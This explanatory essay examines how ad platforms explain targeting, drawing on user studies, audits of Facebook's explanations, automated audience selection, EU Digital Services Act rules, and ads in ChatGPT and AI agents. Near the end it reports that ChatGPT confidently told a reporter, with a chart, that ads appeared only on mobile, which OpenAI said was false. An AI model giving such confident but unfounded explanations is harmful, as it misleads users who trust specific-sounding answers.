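Besides showing inferred profiles in users' feeds, a platform could add a "share" button. Participant P11 suggested this because he thought his friends would enjoy his list of interests, and the researchers liked the idea because it would let people experiment with an opaque system. But someone who shares a long list as a joke may reveal more than they meant to, such as their politics.

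They also suggested printing the explanation on the ad itself. P11 saw little point in icons ("how many times am I going to click on that?"), and P25 asked why advertisers don't just give the reason. A full explanation could crowd out the ad, so the platform would show only a short reason with a recognizable link to the user's identity, plus a "more" option. Most people would probably never open the details, so it matters a lot who picks the short reason and how.

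The researchers also suggested using the reason a user was targeted as the ad's message. Eleven participants did this without being asked. P6, for example, wrote, "Because you're interested in fashion trends, here is the latest summer dress collection". The researchers think carefully designed ads like this could gradually increase trust, but they did not test any.

Putting the reason in the ad text would solve the clicking problem, because everyone who reads the ad would also read the reason. But it leaves the choice of reason to the advertiser, who will prefer whichever fact sells best and has no motive to mention an income range, even if income did more to narrow the audience. Advertisers also compare ad texts by their sales, so they will keep the most persuasive wording, which may not be the most informative.

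The reason an advertiser gives could also be wrong, because the advertiser writes one message for a whole audience and some people are in that audience by mistake, like the 30-year-old whom Facebook had labeled a baby boomer. Advertisers can still write "because you travel often" in their ads, but the platform should supply a separate explanation that they can't edit.

### Why satisfaction is a poor test

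Eslami and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation people like could be misleading or even completely false about how the ad was selected, and that a user study can't detect this. They wanted transparency to help people protect their privacy, and to help regulators and consumer groups catch misconduct such as illegal targeting. A false explanation does neither, so they wanted researchers to use audits alongside user studies. Audits test a system from outside by giving it known inputs and recording the results.

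A few participants doubted an explanation because they saw no link between it and who they were, not because they had evidence against it. They concluded that it wasn't the real reason, and P31 said, "they're lying." But an ad aimed at every adult in California would have a dull but true explanation. People who judge explanations by personal fit would distrust that one and might believe a false one that flattered them.

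### What an audit of Facebook found

Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues, in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018), separate three processes behind each ad. Facebook first infers attributes from a user's likes, browsing and other records. An advertiser then uses those attributes to select an audience. Finally, an auction matches ads to users, and its outcome depends on the bids, the competing advertisers and who is online. The researchers audited Facebook's explanations of inference and audience selection, and left the auction for future work.

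They recruited 35 people, mainly co-workers and family, to install a browser extension that saved 26,173 ads with their explanations. The researchers didn't know how those ads had actually been targeted, so they also bought their own, promoting holidays in Saarbrücken and Nice. They targeted attributes that Facebook had assigned to the volunteers, and bid about three times the suggested price so that the ads would reach them. Of 135 campaigns, 96 reached at least one volunteer.

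A typical explanation had two parts. The first gave one reason for the ad, such as an interest. The second began "There may be other reasons" and listed age, gender and location. In 79 campaigns the researchers required two or three attributes, but the first part never showed more than one.

Facebook seemed to choose that attribute by a fixed rule. Among attributes of the same type, it showed the one that most users had. If an advertiser targeted people interested in both video games (915 million users) and photography (659 million), the explanation mentioned only video games. When the types differed, demographic attributes took priority over interests, and interests over behaviors. The researchers tested too few combinations to be certain of this rule, but they warn that advertisers could exploit it. Someone targeting a sensitive trait could add a very common attribute, such as using Facebook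 on a mobile device, and the explanation would show that instead.

Even when no one abuses it, this rule serves users badly. Andreou and colleagues note that a rare attribute is more informative than one that 90% of users share, because it better explains why this person got the ad and others didn't.

In some explanations, Facebook also suggested criteria that the advertiser had not used. The researchers chose no location in 65 campaigns, yet Facebook suggested in every explanation that the advertiser might want to reach people in the user's current area. The researchers call this misleading rather than incorrect because Facebook presented it only as a possibility.

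The ad preferences page was also incomplete. It showed none of the attributes that Facebook got from data brokers, although these made up 45% of the predefined attributes available to American advertisers. Facebook's explanations of why it had inferred an interest were vague 97% of the time, for instance citing a page the user had liked without naming it. So participants in the 2018 interviews who became disillusioned with the algorithm were probably judging it by a partial list of their attributes.

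The volunteers were not representative of Facebook users, so the audit can't show how often real advertisers' explanations mislead people. But one counterexample is enough to show that an explanation can be incomplete, and the researchers found many.

Their findings also cast doubt on one of the 2018 study's more reassuring results. Participants were content with the explanation that cited an interest in personal finance and had the same elements as Facebook's standard text. One said it "covers everything." But the explanation would probably have been identical if the advertiser had also required a rarer interest, such as debt consolidation.

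### Facebook's reply

Facebook responded to the audit in a statement to Quartz. Matt Hural, a product manager, said people in the company's tests consistently preferred "a few reasons", so they could adjust their settings. The company said it was working to fix the location problem. It defended the word "may", saying that its own algorithm, not just the advertiser's selections, could be the reason for an ad. It said its review process aimed to catch malicious advertisers before their ads appeared. Quartz added that Facebook had stopped offering targeting data from brokers since the audit came out.

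The 2018 interviews give some support to the claim that people prefer short explanations. But that doesn't justify showing the most common attribute instead of the most informative one. Users also can't adjust a setting for an attribute they never see. Facebook's defense of the word "may" was stronger, and it has become more important as the company's software has taken over more of the targeting.

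### What changes when software picks the audience

Automation moves much of the decision from audience selection to matching, the process that Andreou and colleagues had left aside. Suppose the Denver bike shop now uses Advantage+ and supplies only a budget, a country and a picture of a bike. Meta's software shows the ad to the cyclist because her activity resembles that of people who recently bought bikes. An explanation that the shop wants to reach adults in the United States would be true and would include everything the shop chose about its audience, but it would also apply to every American adult who didn't get the ad.

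Two Princeton researchers looked for signs of this problem in early 2024 in their study *Why am I Still Seeing This*. They had 201 Facebook users submit 3,868 ads and the accompanying explanations, in three rounds about a week apart. Meta does not disclose which ads use Advantage+, so the researchers looked at local ads as an indirect test. They expected the explanation for an ad about a nearby house or event to mention the area or something the user had done. Instead, 67% of explanations for local ads listed nothing more specific than age, gender, language and the United States as the location. Another 17% listed an interest, and 16% listed activity, such as visiting the advertiser's website.

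We would expect this if software were finding local customers within a nationwide audience. But the researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether Advantage+ was responsible, and some advertisers may have chosen broad audiences by hand. In either case, the explanations may have accurately described the advertisers' choices but left out how Meta's software picked these users from such a large audience.

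The study also tested whether users could act on what they learned. Facebook lets people choose to "see less" of an ad topic, and the researchers asked a random half of participants to do this for either parenting or weight control. The table gives the average share of ads related to the topic, with partly related ads counted as half.

| Topic and group | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Parenting, chose "see less" | 16.3% | 13.9% |
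| Parenting, did not | 13.0% | 19.1% |
| Weight control, chose "see less" | 3.8% | 11.4% |
| Weight control, did not | 2.9% | 16.1% |

The design may have caused part of the increases, since the researchers had people with no related ads visit the websites of relevant advertisers. The groups did not differ by a statistically significant amount on either topic, and the researchers conclude that the setting is ineffective. That conclusion is too strong, because both differences favored the setting and only 74 people used it. Still, there is good reason to expect the setting to work poorly. Facebook promises that advertisers can't target these users by an interest in the topic, but this has no effect on ads from advertisers who never selected that interest.

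Software's choices are also harder to explain than an advertiser's. Cai, Shenoy and Gupta, who worked on the problem at Meta, describe models that take extremely complex inputs and make unintuitive connections between a person's activity and an ad. Meta chains several such models together, and the explanation has to appear within one or two seconds. Any short explanation will therefore simplify, and a plausible one ("you liked a cycling page") may not be faithful to how the models chose the ad.

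An ad platform could test whether an explanation is misleading by deleting the activity it cites, keeping the rival bids fixed, and seeing whether the ad still wins the auction. Outsiders can't run this test because they don't have the models or the bids. In *Why am I seeing this*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) describe earlier research that used a similar method on recommendation systems, looking for the smallest set of a user's past actions whose removal would change the recommendation.

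Chen and colleagues built a rougher test that users can run themselves. A language model invents several people who differ mainly in one trait, such as age, and the tool loads their data into a browser to see which ads each one gets. Fifteen people tried it and found patterns that supported their guesses about targeting. But a language model also labels each ad with the group it seems to be aimed at, so the tool may confirm a user's guess because the labels reflect the same stereotype. The tool also can't show why a particular ad reached a real person.

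### What platforms tell people now

Meta now explains some of its own part in choosing ads. In *Increasing Our Ads Transparency* (2023), Pedro Pavón, a Meta privacy director, announced that "Why am I seeing this ad?" would summarize how a person's activity on and off Meta's services "may inform" the company's machine-learning models and illustrate how the models connect topics. Meta launched this on Facebook and had extended it to Instagram's feed, Stories and Reels by April 2025. This is better than listing only the advertiser's choices. But the new "may" has much the same weakness as the old one, since a topic that could have influenced the models didn't necessarily do so.

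Google has been less specific, at least on YouTube, where Benzaamia and colleagues found largely generic explanations up to March 2025.

Kieserman, Andreou and colleagues (2026), in *Reckless Designs and Broken Promises*, cite earlier research to say that users still have no adequate way to learn why they were targeted. Their own experiment shows one reason this matters. They ran ads on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and could identify most of the people who commented and, on Meta's platforms, most of those who reacted, for example with a "like". An advertiser who targets people by household income could therefore identify people in a given income bracket, who might not know they were targeted by income. The researchers targeted all American adults, so they learned nothing sensitive. Their finding is another reason for caution about turning the explanation into the ad, because such ads would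 encourage people to respond to a description of themselves.

Article 26 of the EU's Digital Services Act now requires online platforms to give users meaningful information, easily accessible from the ad, about the "main parameters" that determined who would see it and, where applicable, how to change them. Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025), in *The EU Digital Services Act*, read this as a duty to explain each ad, though it may not cover secondary factors. On that reading, general accounts of targeting, like those that participants disliked in the 2018 study, would not be enough.

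The requirement covers more than the parameters that the advertiser chose. If Meta's models did most of the selecting, a list of the advertiser's criteria would seem to leave out the main parameters, though regulators would have to decide what counts as "main" in a model with a vast number of inputs. The Act also requires the largest platforms to keep public repositories of their ads, which helps outsiders do the kind of checking that Eslami and colleagues wanted.

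On December 3, 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had breached the Digital Services Act by failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam ads (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*). The findings are about how Meta assesses and reduces this risk, which falls under a different part of the law from how it explains targeting. If the Commission confirms them, it could fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to Xinhua's *EU says Meta breaches Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission says that millions of scam ads were viewed billions of times in the EU, which gives reason to doubt Facebook's 2018 assurance that its review process would deal with malicious advertisers.

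### Ads in AI assistants

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026, and by August had launched them in countries including Britain, Brazil and Japan (OpenAI, *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). The ads appear to adults on the free plan and the paid Go plan. According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, the company selects ads using the current conversation, the ad's content and the advertiser's targeting choices. If personalization is on, it can also use past chats, saved memories and earlier responses to ads.

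Users can open "About this ad" from a menu to learn why they are seeing an ad, and their settings list the topics used to personalize ads. But the help page gives no example of these explanations, so it is unclear whether they would identify the topic or past chat behind a particular ad.

Users might also ask ChatGPT about their ads, which is risky because OpenAI runs ads on a separate system and ChatGPT can't see an ad unless the user shares it. The help page does not say that sharing an ad also gives ChatGPT the reasons it was selected, so any answer about those reasons may be a guess. AdExchanger's *I asked ChatGPT where my ads were* describes a reporter who asked why they weren't getting ads. ChatGPT replied, with a chart, that ads appeared only on mobile devices, but OpenAI said this was wrong. The false answer was specific and easy to understand, as participants in the 2018 study wanted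 explanations to be.

AI agents that search on a person's behalf pose a more basic problem, because an ad may reach the agent without a disclosure. The agent may then be unable to tell that it is an ad, and it has no disclosure to pass on to the user. *Ads for Agents* (2026) examined 6,499 ads that 226 servers returned to agents and found that 42.2% had none of the five disclosure elements the researchers checked for.

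### Which proposals have platforms adopted?

Inferred profiles are somewhat easier to reach than in 2018. Meta now links to its ad preferences from more pages of its explanation tool, and ChatGPT users can look up their ad topics. But users still have to look for this information themselves, which many participants in Bryson and colleagues' study found hard.

Platforms have made less progress on putting a short reason in the ad. Both Meta and OpenAI keep their explanations behind a three-dot menu. OpenAI's list of the parts of a ChatGPT ad, written for advertisers, includes a name, a logo, a headline and an image, but no reason for showing the ad. In Kim and colleagues' field experiments on loyalty-program sites, a visible reason slightly increased clicks, though companies may fear that it would put customers off. Neither Meta's nor OpenAI's documentation describes making the reason the ad's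 message, and it's probably better that way.

Platforms should show a short reason, chosen by a published rule. The reason should be the factor that did most to single out this person, even if another is more common or more flattering, and the text should make clear whether the advertiser or the platform's software chose that factor. For someone like P5, who didn't want an ad to mention his income, platforms could put sensitive factors behind the "more" option and visibly note that the short reason is incomplete. More detail has rarely raised trust in experiments, so platforms may have little commercial reason to do this. Regulators would probably have to require it, and auditors would have to check that platforms follow their own rule, since users can't tell when a factor is missing.
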